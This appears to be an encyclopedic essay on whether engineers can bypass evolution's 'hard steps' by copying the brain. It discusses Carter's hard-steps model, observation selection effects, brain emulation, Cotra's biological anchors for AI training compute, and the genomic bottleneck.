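# Copying an evolved solution as a way around a hard evolutionary search

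## Hard steps in evolution and what they were taken to show about AI

Copying an evolved solution means building something by studying or imitating a product of evolution, without repeating the search that first produced it. This bears on an old dispute about artificial intelligence (AI) over whether human evolution is evidence that engineers can build a machine with human abilities. Some writers take the existence of human brains as a sign that the problem is manageable. Others reply that evolution may have produced them only through extraordinary luck, in which case its success would not show that engineers are likely to succeed. But an engineer who can examine a finished brain, or learn from what people do, may not need the same luck.

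### A search without foresight

Natural selection works on what already exists. Genes mutate at random, and a helpful mutation spreads because its carriers leave more descendants. This can happen quickly when a change is useful right away. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), the astrophysicist Brandon Carter estimated that a breeding advantage of about one percent could bring about major changes within a few thousand generations, which for humans is well under 100,000 years. By the same reckoning, evolution took tens of thousands of times longer to produce a scientific civilization than it would have if selection had steadily favored changes in that direction.

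It did not push steadily because selection favours immediate advantage in local conditions, and the conditions keep changing. Carter's example is the animals that adapted from sea to land and then back to the sea. A process like this also does badly with structures that pay off only when they are nearly complete. Even a crude light detector is useful almost everywhere, so eyes came easily. Wings arose in only a few lineages, since the beginnings of a wing are usually a burden. Freely turning wheels, which even the simplest human machines contain, were absent from every organism Carter knew of. (The usual counterexample is the bacterial flagellum, which does rotate, but no known animal travels on wheels.)

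### Carter's hard steps

Carter modelled the long road to a civilization as a number of intermediate steps, each with a fixed probability λ of occurring per unit of time. The average wait for a step is then 1/λ. Steps with a short average wait will almost certainly happen, and the model can ignore them. A hard step is an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time is longer than the period in which its planet can support life. Carter's own word was "critical", and he set the bar a little lower, at a significant fraction of that period. With n such steps, all equally difficult, the probability of having completed them by time t is

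P(t) = (1 − e^(−λt))^n ≈ (λt)^n when λt is small.

Carter inferred that there were hard steps from a coincidence between two timescales. Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization, and the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion. Nothing connects the pace of biology with the rate at which a star burns hydrogen, so the typical time for intelligence to evolve could in principle have been almost anything. It would be a fluke if it matched the Sun's lifetime. If it were much shorter, a civilization should have appeared when the Earth was young. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than the lifetime of a star like the Sun allows. On the rare planets where it does evolve, it must do so before the star's stable lifetime ends, and the power law implies that it will usually do so towards the end of the available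 time. Observers on such a planet should therefore expect to find themselves late in that period, as humans do.

The same power law limits the number of hard steps. Among planets that succeed before a deadline T, the share that has succeeded by time t is (t/T)^n, where n is the number of hard steps. On Carter's dates, the share that succeeds at least as early as Earth did is 40 percent with one hard step, 16 percent with two and about 6 percent with three. He settled on one or two, and suggested the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" as candidates.

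Later work brought the deadline forward, because the biosphere may die out long before the Sun leaves its stable phase. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, cite models in which the biosphere, or at least its land plants, dies out 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now. On these estimates, humans arrived 70 to 80 percent of the way through the window, which allows for more hard steps. Carter revisited the number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, 21 percent of successful planets would have produced intelligent life as early as Earth did. Earth's timing is therefore unremarkable with seven steps, but would start to look unlikely with many more.

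The dates cannot show how hard each step was. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes an illustration by Hanson in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Among the attempts that succeed, the two easy locks typically take about their expected times, while the other three take around a quarter of an hour each, so the times don't distinguish the 1-hour lock from the 100-hour one. A lock with an expected time of a million years would also take around a quarter of an hour. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) reports that the same model dates from 1953, when it was used to explain how cancers arise through a series of rare mutations, and that observation has since confirmed its power law for cancer.

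Researchers still dispute whether Earth's history contains any hard steps. The usual candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*, largely because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give two reasons why an event might look unique without being improbable. The first lineage to make the change may have filled the available niche and kept others from making it, or other lineages may have made it too but died out without leaving a trace. Biologists long thought that a complex cell had captured a photosynthetic bacterium only once, in the event that produced plant chloroplasts. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody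 would know about them. On this view, humans came late because the planet took billions of years to become habitable for creatures like them, and no step was improbable once conditions allowed it.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and Hanson replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that roughly three to nine hard steps still account reasonably well for most of the record. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture that the truly difficult transitions were the genetic code and symbolic language, which is close to Carter's original pair. A code does nothing without machinery to interpret it, and that machinery depends on the code, so both must become stable together. If they are right about language, one of the hard steps lies in the part of human evolution that a designer of intelligent machines would most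 like to reproduce.

### The evolutionary argument for AI

The optimistic argument is older than Carter's paper and starts from the fact that evolution succeeded. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) held that designing the equal of any naturally evolved thing is "not an impossibly difficult task". He saw technology as working like evolution, by trying many possibilities and combining the successes, but orders of magnitude faster. He took octopuses and crows as signs that intelligence is easier to construct than people assume, and flight as a precedent. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and people far surpassed them within a few decades of the first aeroplanes. He thought AI mainly lacked computing power and needed a hundred thousand to a million times more of it.

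The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasons that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do this, people can probably produce AI before long, by which he means within centuries. Evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, he argues, so people, who have both, should be able to do the job much faster. He also lists possible objections, including that evolution needed "an enormous amount of luck".

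Shulman and Bostrom took up the matter of luck. They set out what they call the argument from problem difficulty, which in slightly simplified wording runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
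4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will, before long, produce human-level machine intelligence.

(A related argument supposes that engineers could rerun evolution on fast computers, and it depends on how much computation that would take.) Shulman and Bostrom regard premise 1 as well established and are willing to grant premise 4, which leaves premises 2 and 3 in question.

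Premise 3, the step from evolution to engineers, is appealing because a search guided by theory and planning ought to find anything blind mutation can find, and with less effort. Shulman makes this argument in a set of slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, which treats evolution's difficulty as an upper bound on ours. The bound is not automatic, because engineers have less time and fewer resources than evolution had. Shulman and Bostrom add that confidence in engineers has to rest on something other than the evolutionary record. They also point out that anyone with enough of this confidence no longer needs the argument, because sufficiently clever engineers could solve even problems that were extremely hard for blind evolution. Shulman's slides list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are relatively hard for evolution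 and relatively easy for modern civilization. So if evolution solved a problem easily, that is some evidence that engineers can too, but evolution's difficulty with a problem is much weaker evidence that engineers will find it hard.

### The observation selection effect

Premise 2 looks innocent. Evolution did produce intelligence, after all, with one planet and a few billion years. To show what is wrong with the inference, Shulman and Bostrom describe two ways the world might be. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent inhabitants. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so that only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life ever gets there. (The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms.)

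Whether intelligence is likely or unlikely to evolve on a given planet, every civilization that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced its ancestors, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no one to ask the question. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Evidence can favor one hypothesis over another only if the two give it different probabilities. Here both hypotheses make it certain that the people asking will find they evolved, so that finding can't favor either one.

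Carter gives the everyday example of a farmer who wants to know whether mice or rats are eating the wheat in his barn. He sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small for rats, he can't tell from the catch which animal is responsible.

The effect does not undermine every inference from biology. Shulman contrasts intelligence, which any observer is bound to find, with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. A civilization could easily arise on a planet where no animal had sonar, so if sonar were very hard to evolve, most observers would see none. Its presence on Earth is therefore a fair sign that it is not absurdly difficult to evolve.

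How much this objection weakens the evolutionary argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers of some kind, so the mere fact that they evolved does not change the odds of the two scenarios. Under the self-indication assumption, one's existence is also evidence for hypotheses with many observers. This multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by about 10^1000 and almost entirely removes the objection.

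Those who reject that second assumption have to look at the details of the record, where Shulman and Bostrom find moderate support for premise 2. Several distant branches of the animal kingdom independently developed fairly clever species. The timing model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step fell within the roughly 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. But a single hard step could still have made human intelligence very unlikely to evolve. As the locks illustrate, the model can limit the number of hard steps in a period without limiting how hard any of them was.

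### If intelligence was hard to evolve

If Hard Intelligence is true, Premise 2 fails, and evolution's success gives no reason to expect engineers to succeed. It also gives little reason to expect them to fail. Premise 3 covers only problems that were not hard for evolution, and engineers sometimes solve problems that were, as they did with nuclear reactors.

The two searches also differ in their starting points, since engineers have billions of finished brains to work from and natural selection had none. The selection effect guarantees this difference. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10^1000, anyone there who wonders how it arose has a working example available. Shulman comes close to this point when he says that early hard steps seem less relevant to AI, because people who already have computers don't need to invent multicellular bodies, and that animal nervous systems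 are easier to study and dissect.

Such a specimen is at least an existence proof, meaning evidence that something can be done, but not of how to do it. Moravec used birds in this way. But anatomists can also cut a brain open and trace its wiring, and anyone can record what people say and do. Both methods provide information about the solution itself, however improbable that solution was.

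## The argument that an existing solution makes the search unnecessary

If engineers can study a finished brain, the luck that evolution needed to produce one may not matter to them. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A working product of the hard step exists, and people can examine it.
2. The step was hard because the design was hard to find, not because the design is hard to build or run.
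3. People can read the part that was hard to find from the product, at a feasible cost.
4. They can make what they have read work in another medium.
5. So the step's difficulty for evolution is only weak evidence that engineers will find it difficult.

For AI, the original medium is living tissue and the other medium is a computer. The argument from problem difficulty, which Shulman and Bostrom examined, depends on the assumption that intelligence was not hard to evolve. This argument does not, so it could be sound even on a planet where intelligence had evolved against odds of 10^1000 to 1. But it only removes one reason to expect engineers to fail. They must still read the design, adapt it and run the result, and any of these steps could require more resources than they have.

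### Five locks and a list of combinations

The five locks that illustrated the timing of hard steps also show how much time copying can save. In Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998), the locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each. The last lock has 100,000 combinations, so an expected time of 100 hours means a thousand random tries an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. The expected times for all five locks total about 111 hours. A thief with only one hour will open them all about once in ten thousand attempts.

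Suppose that one thief gets lucky and writes the combinations down. The list has 15 digits, or about 50 bits of information. A second thief with the list doesn't need luck and needs only five tries, which take 18 seconds at the same pace.

Copying the combination saves more time when the lock is harder to pick. Each extra dial multiplies the expected search by ten but adds only one digit to copy. A lock that takes a million years to pick would have about 13 dials, so its combination would be shorter than a credit card number. A longer search does suggest a longer combination, which takes slightly longer to copy, so the conclusion is that the evidence is weak rather than nonexistent.

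The second thief's advantage depends on all four premises. If the first thief scrambled the dials and left no list, the second thief has nothing to examine and still faces 111 hours of work, even knowing that someone opened the locks. If there is a list, but the door behind the locks has rusted so badly that anyone would need 100 hours to force it, then the combinations were never the main obstacle.

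The third premise can fail in two ways. The combination may be inside a sealed lock, and cutting through the steel to reach it may take more work than the search. Or the list may be in a script that the thief can't read, though it could still help. If each digit has its own unfamiliar symbol, opening the one-dial lock by trial reveals the meaning of one symbol, which shortens the work on the other locks. If the first four locks use all ten digits between them, a methodical thief needs at most 317 tries to open all five, or about 19 minutes. So a partly understood record may shorten a search without replacing it.

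Finally, the second thief may want to open a different set of locks. Even a complete and legible list won't help with those, because it only works on the locks it came from.

### Copying, existence proofs and redesign

A thief is copying only if he uses the list of combinations. If he merely hears that someone opened the locks, he has an existence proof, which may be a good reason to keep trying but doesn't shorten the search. If he brings bolt cutters, he has redesigned the solution and would have got in just as quickly if nobody had ever found the combinations.

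Real projects usually mix all three. The contribution of copying is the extra time success would have taken if people had known that the product existed but had been unable to study it. If it would have taken no longer, copying contributed nothing. For the thieves, the comparison is between 111 hours and 18 seconds.

The test gives a less clear answer for flight, Moravec's precedent for AI. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, which would count as copying a principle. But people had watched birds for thousands of years without learning to fly, so access to the specimen was clearly not enough. Nobody can rerun the history of aviation without birds to watch, so how much they contributed remains a matter of judgment. Machine learning researchers, by contrast,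 can perform an ablation, in which they remove or replace one component of a system and measure what is lost.

### The brain as a template

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered using the brain as a template several times. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) considered building an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, with the brain's learning rules and something like the initial structure of an infant's brain. The network would learn the rest from experience supplied by cameras, microphones and touch sensors. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by about 2012.

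The guess was too optimistic, since neuroscientists still disagree about how the brain learns. Bostrom also thought that backpropagation, a training method that calculates how much each connection contributed to a network's error, was biologically unrealistic and scaled badly. It now trains the largest networks, so engineers needed less of the brain's own method than he had supposed.

Bostrom's more general case for the template does not depend on that forecast. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, he argued that the ultimate success of brain-inspired approaches "seems more certain" than that of others, because researchers can make progress through "piecemeal reverse-engineering" of the brain, the only working example of general intelligence that anyone has. He added that an unnatural or hybrid approach might still succeed sooner.

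*Superintelligence* (2014) treats imitation of the brain as a matter of degree. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the book's second chapter, describes a range that starts with whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. The range extends to machines that borrow only a few key insights from the brain and may be very unlike a person.

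In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom says that programmers who borrow principles from the brain might succeed without getting "all the messy biological details right". Emulation, at the other end of the range, would need very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". As the four premises describe, people would avoid a search for ideas by taking on a large job of scanning and computing. Bostrom has some reservations about borrowing from the brain. He compares it to copying a classmate's exam answers, which takes less understanding than working them out, and he would prefer developers who know what they are building.

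Others have used the template similarly. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil calls the brain a source of knowledge that could greatly speed up the design of intelligent machines. Chalmers gives the most explicit argument. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will before long be able to emulate it, and that an emulation of it would be AI. He concludes that there will be AI before long unless something like a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

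Chalmers presents the emulation argument alongside his evolutionary argument, as separate support for the same claim. If evolution needed enormous luck, the evolutionary argument is weaker, but the emulation argument is unaffected because none of its premises concerns how brains came to exist. However, Chalmers notes that beyond a certain point, a more accurate emulation is no more intelligent, so emulation alone leads only to human-level AI. An emulation might still run faster than a brain, or help researchers find a method that they can extend.

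### Programmers in evolution's place

Byrnes separates evolution's difficulty from the engineer's in another way. He writes that many people who think about AI safety expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arise much as the brain did. In their view, programmers will run an automated search such as gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors, until it produces an intelligent algorithm whose workings nobody planned. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely. He prefers to compare the human genome to the code that programmers write, a lifetime of learning to the training of the system, and an adult's thoughts and actions to those of the trained system. In this comparison, programmers take the place of evolution, which produced the genome.

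His first reason is that people have always imitated nature by designing things directly. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, then built and tested prototypes, rather than breeding generations of machines and keeping the best fliers. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves, and at most used automated search to tune some of the settings.

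Byrnes also argues that the division of labor makes sense. Automated search is good at producing algorithms that are extremely complicated but take little computation to run. For example, a program that recognizes trucks in photographs has to capture countless details of shape and color, but it can process an image in a fraction of a second. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few general principles, such as the idea that something seen once is likely to turn up again, and take a lot of computation to run. If every candidate had to build up a common-sense picture of the world from nothing, a single trial might take months. Rather than wait decades for a blind search to work through such trials, programmers would look at each result, form a hypothesis and change the code.

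This differs slightly from the argument from copying. The programmers Byrnes describes may take ideas from the brain, but they also use mathematics and trial and error, so their work is partly redesign. They might succeed even if nobody could read the brain's design, but they have to be clever enough to devise a learning algorithm that can reach human level. Byrnes believes they are, but accepts that others may doubt it. If they had a readable template, they would not need to be as clever.

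He took GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, as strong evidence that a simple learning algorithm designed by people can acquire a common-sense model of the world. But he conceded that the trained model could learn a little from the text it was given, and that an automated search had produced this ability. He doubted that such learning would go far enough, and said that his case against a model that starts with knowledge and extends it unaided was probably the weakest point in that part of his argument. Later language models can learn much more from the text they are given than GPT-3 could. People still write the learning algorithm, but automated search has produced more of these systems' ability to learn than his comparison suggests.

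### A specimen for everyone who asks

Of the four premises, the existence of a specimen is the easiest to defend, because anyone who questions it has an evolved brain. The selection effect that hides how hard brains were to evolve also guarantees that observers have one to use as a template. The argument can consistently rely on both facts, because people can study a brain even though they can't infer from their own how rare brains are in the universe.

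The guarantee covers only the finished product, not the history behind it. That history may include a hidden prerequisite, an inconspicuous earlier change without which the later step would not work. The guarantee also provides no specimen more intelligent than a person. Researchers may not take a living person apart, so they depend on donated tissue, animals and methods that do no harm.

### Whether the design was the hard part

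The second premise may well be false as stated. Shulman and Bostrom point out that there is often little natural selection for intelligence. A more capable brain may use more energy and take longer to mature, and where animals tend to die young, an ability to learn has little time to become useful. Perhaps workable designs were within reach many times, but their disadvantages outweighed their benefits. Byrnes suggests another obstacle, unrelated to the brain's design. Much of human ability depends on a culture full of ideas, but early humans gained nothing by sharing ideas unless others listened, or by listening unless others shared.

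Neither possibility weakens the conclusion much, because engineers can give their machines electricity and a library of human writing on the first day. The argument works only if nothing else that held evolution back also holds engineers back.

The most obvious obstacle that copying and searching might share is the computing power needed to run a brain. Bostrom estimated this at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, and the fastest supercomputers now exceed 10^18. But he later calculated that simulating the brain in the detail planned for Blue Brain, a Swiss project begun in 2005 to model a small piece of cortex, would take about 2 × 10^19. The premise looks safe if a copy can leave out most of the biology, but less safe if it can't.

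### Reading the design

Bostrom himself raised the main worry about how much would have to be read from the brain. The brain might rely on "a colossal amount of genetic hardwiring", so that each mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit. Anyone copying the design would then have to recover all of those circuits.

He thought the evidence was against this. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features. In people blind since early childhood, the visual cortex can help with reading Braille by touch. After a large injury to a young brain, other areas of cortex can often take over the lost function. The cortex also has much the same structure across regions and species. These findings suggest that a fairly general learning process builds most of the specialized circuits, and that the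 inborn part is much smaller than the adult result.

These findings reduce how much of the brain people have to read, but they don't show that the brain is easy to read. A simple general learning process could still be very difficult to infer from living tissue. The pattern also has exceptions. People need the hippocampus to form new memories of facts and events, and no other region makes up for its loss. Whales and dolphins have larger cortices than humans but no comparable language. Bostrom suspected that relatively simple changes in a few basic parameters account for the difference, though he could not say which.

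Progress in reading a design may also be hard to see from outside. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes emulation as a kind of theft and imagines an advanced civilization that keeps its nanotechnology locked up nearby. Better lock-picking tools would bring no nanotechnology for years, then a great deal at once. If emulation is like this, the lack of a working human emulation today does not show that the approach is failing. Copying principles should produce results gradually, as Bostrom's word "piecemeal" implies, so a long period without useful results would be stronger evidence against it.

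Another participant in the same discussion mentions a cipher called Nimbus, which shows that people can sometimes break a cipher by studying how it responds to inputs, without looking inside a device that holds the key. Its designer believed that an attacker could do no better than try all 2^128 possible keys, or about 3 × 10^38. Analysts broke it in around a thousand steps, using the encrypted versions of 256 messages they had chosen. The participant adds that this rarely happens to ciphers that have been around for a long time. So a product's behavior can reveal what a blind search would take longer than the age of the universe to find, but only for some products. Natural selection put no pressure on the brain to hide its workings, as a cipher is designed to hide its key, or to make them easy to understand.

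### Moving the design to another medium

The last premise fails if the brain's design works only in a brain. Chalmers discusses two arguments that no computer could do what people do. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that human thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denies that the brain works by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that even if they are right, the brain may still be a mechanical system, and engineers could build an artificial one that uses the same processes. He measures intelligence purely by behavior, so he sets aside the objection that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind.

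The reply to Penrose preserves the premise by changing the medium. An artificial device that exploited unusual quantum processes would not be an ordinary computer, and nobody yet knows how to build one. Chalmers shows that the design could probably work outside biology, but AI developers who want to run it on the machines they have would need it to work on those machines too.

The physicist Richard Jones has a more practical objection, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports briefly. He argues that an emulation would have to simulate the brain down to its molecules and that this is infeasible. If he is right, a map of every connection in a brain would not be enough to emulate it, because the connections work only with the chemistry around them. This is less of a problem for engineers who copy a principle, since they can build it in whatever way suits a computer, but they have to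 work out which features of the original matter.

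## The cost of evolution's search and the size of what it found

How much work copying can save depends on how much work the original search took and how much information it produced. For the five locks, the search took 111 hours and produced about 50 bits. Several researchers have made rough estimates of both quantities for the human brain. Their estimates for the search vary by ten orders of magnitude, but biologists know the size of the human genome almost exactly.

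### A billion years in one

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation evolution's search would take when they asked whether engineers could rerun it on fast computers. They counted only nervous systems, because engineers with electric power don't have to reinvent the chemistry that supplies a cell with energy. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, they have 10^24 in total. This estimate is generous, because most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied the total by ten to cover all other animals. Humans barely affect the result, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in total.

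The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second, and one that reproduces the neuron's electrical behavior realistically takes 1.2 million. Dividing the neuron into many connected compartments multiplies that by another 1,000 to 10,000. A model that treats neurons in groups can take 100 to 1,000 times less computation per neuron than the simple one. The range is therefore 1 to about 10^10 operations per second for each neuron.

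To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life. The most detailed simulation then requires

10^25 neurons × 10^10 operations per second × 10^9 = 10^44 operations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44. The top of the range follows from their inputs, but the bottom does not. At one operation per neuron per second, the least demanding simulation requires 10^34. A figure of 10^31 would mean only one operation per neuron every 17 minutes.

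The correction strengthens their conclusion that even another century of progress in computing would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would bring supercomputers to almost exactly 10^31 operations per second, which is just about enough for the least demanding simulation if the printed figure is used. Reaching the corrected figure would take about 120 years.

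Engineers would not have to repeat all of this work. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of natural selection acts on contests between immune systems and parasites. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, with tests that gradually become harder. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings might be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", a range so wide that the real figure is unknown.

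### Cotra's anchors and the training runs of 2026

In 2020 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra used similar estimates to predict when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarizes the method, which uses several quantities from biology as guesses at how much computation the training would need.

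One of these guesses, the evolution anchor, is the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra took a tiny worm, the nematode, as the typical ancestor. With 10^21 of them alive at any time, each performing about 10,000 operations per second, over roughly 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 operations. (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, gives 10^45, which does not match Cotra's own calculation.)

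Shulman and Bostrom's corrected low end, sustained for a year, comes to 3 × 10^41 operations. The close agreement is partly luck, since Cotra's worms have about a thirtieth as many neurons as the insects, but she allowed about 33 times as many operations per neuron. Both totals leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* objects that a rerun of evolution might need a simulated world that takes far more computation to run than the stored text or simple games used to train AI today. If so, 10^41 is not a safe upper limit.

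The lifetime anchor is much smaller. A brain performing 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 operations. Cotra expected training to take more computation than that, because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts and companies had already come close to this amount without producing anything transformative. After adjusting for both, she arrived at a central estimate of about 10^28. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5 percent and the evolution anchor 10 percent, with most of the rest going to estimates that combined the brain's processing power with trends in machine learning.

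By 2026, training runs had passed the unadjusted lifetime figure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such runs, lists Grok 4's as the largest known. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov estimates a higher figure for the largest models of 2026, counting only pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict a very large body of text.

| What the total covers | Operations | Multiple of one lifetime | Source |
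|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain, birth to age 32 | 10^24 | 1 | Cotra |
| Training of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | Epoch AI |
| Pretraining of the largest 2026 models | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1,300 | Nesov |
| All animal brains, estimated from worms | 10^41 | 10^17 | Cotra |
| All animal brains, estimated from insects | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^27 | Shulman and Bostrom, corrected |

The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace they would reach 10^41 operations in about 20 years, but Nesov expects growth to slow to elevenfold over the three years from 2028 to 2031. If growth continued at that slower rate, they would reach 10^41 operations in the 2060s.

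Developers have achieved a great deal with far less computation than evolution used. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and a growing number of those that take hours. Cotra's forecast, centered on the 2050s, now looks too late, mainly because she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200 percent a year.

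This success may still depend partly on evolution's search. The text used in pretraining comes from people with evolved brains, so developers may be getting some of the results of that search without repeating it. Comparing a network's training with a single lifetime is also somewhat unfair. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, points out that a newborn animal starts with what evolution has built into it, whereas an artificial network often starts with random connections. The network's training has to do the work of both evolution and childhood, and Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

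### Luck and the length of the answer

All these totals cover only one planet. If intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life, the search takes something like 10^1041 operations per success on average, counting the planets where it fails, but the resulting brain is no bigger.

As with the locks, the answer could still be short. If the luck was in finding the right design, rather than in the climate or the order of events, odds of 1 in 10^1000 correspond to only about 3,300 bits.

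Most of the genome cannot have come from lucky guesses of this kind. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. If each creature had been an independent guess at a DNA sequence, 10^40 of them would have been about enough to find one particular sequence of 66 base pairs, the units in which DNA stores information. The human genome has about 3 billion. Evolution could produce something that long only by keeping partial successes and building on them.

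### Why the genome cannot list the brain's connections

Each base pair is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits. That is 750 megabytes, or roughly the contents of an old compact disc, as *Lost in translation* puts it.

Nobody knows how much of this specifies the brain's learning rules and its drives, such as hunger and fear. Total genome size is a poor guide, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. The worm *C. elegans* has about 100 million base pairs and only 302 neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a complete table of which neurons connect to which would need at most 90,000 bits. Even if the worm's genome contained that table, it would take up less than 1/2,000 of the genome.

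The adult human brain has far too many connections for such a table. Zador estimates that it has about 10^11 neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, or at least 10^14 in total, and other estimates reach 10^15. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a list of 10^14 connections needs 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes, which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even at one bit per connection, the list would be about 17,000 times too big for the genome.

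Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Since the genome can't list the connections, it must contain rules for growing them. These rules can be very short. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbors" produces a grid of any size. Another of Zador's examples is the instruction to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. That instruction fits on one line but takes a huge amount of computation to carry out, so turning a short description of a brain into a brain could also take a lot of computation.

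Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether short rules could also produce a specific skill. They started with a network that recognizes handwritten digits using about 600,000 adjustable connection strengths, or parameters. They gave each neuron in it a label, loosely modeled on the molecules that mark real neurons. A second network, with about 2,000 parameters, used the labels of any two neurons to calculate how strongly to connect them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network a little, fitted the small one to the result, and used the small one to rebuild the large one.

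The small network could generate a large one that identified 94 percent of new digits correctly before any further training. Guessing would give 10 percent, and ordinary training reached about 98 percent. When the description was compressed about 1,000-fold, the untrained network still got 79 percent right, so a compact set of rules can build a network that has a skill before it is trained.

The researchers had hoped that compression would also bring out more general principles, but the digit rules slightly slowed learning to recognize clothes. In a larger network trained on color photographs, compression provided a head start but did not speed up learning. The experiment also saved no search, because the researchers had to train the large network to find the small one. An engineer copying the brain would want to read the compact rules from the finished product, which the researchers did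 not do.

### A million lines of code

The genome's small size caused a public argument in August 2010. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) recounts that Kurzweil had predicted people would reverse-engineer the brain by 2030 and argued from the genome's size that this was manageable. According to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, which reprinted a reply by the biologist PZ Myers, Kurzweil reasoned that compression would remove the genome's many repetitions and shrink it to about 50 million bytes. He estimated that about half of that describes the brain, and that 25 million bytes is equivalent to a million lines of code.

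Myers called the premise "utterly false". He argued that the genome contains molecular tools and conditional instructions that make cells respond to their surroundings, not the brain's design, and that the brain takes shape through interactions between cells, which biologists barely understand. Kurzweil answered that he was making a point about information, against people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code, and was not proposing to build a brain from its genome. In a second reply, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) insisted that the genome is only a seed and that the process it starts keeps adding information.

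Kurzweil had the better case on the narrow question of information. Neuroscientists make the same argument in *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”*, citing the mathematical result that a program cannot produce anything more complex than the program and its data together. They conclude that a full wiring map would be hugely redundant. Interactions between cells can create a lot of structure without adding much information. *Constructive connectomics* describes one way this could happen. As cells divide, related cells end up near one another with similar patterns of gene activity, and these patterns form gradients that growing nerve fibers can follow.

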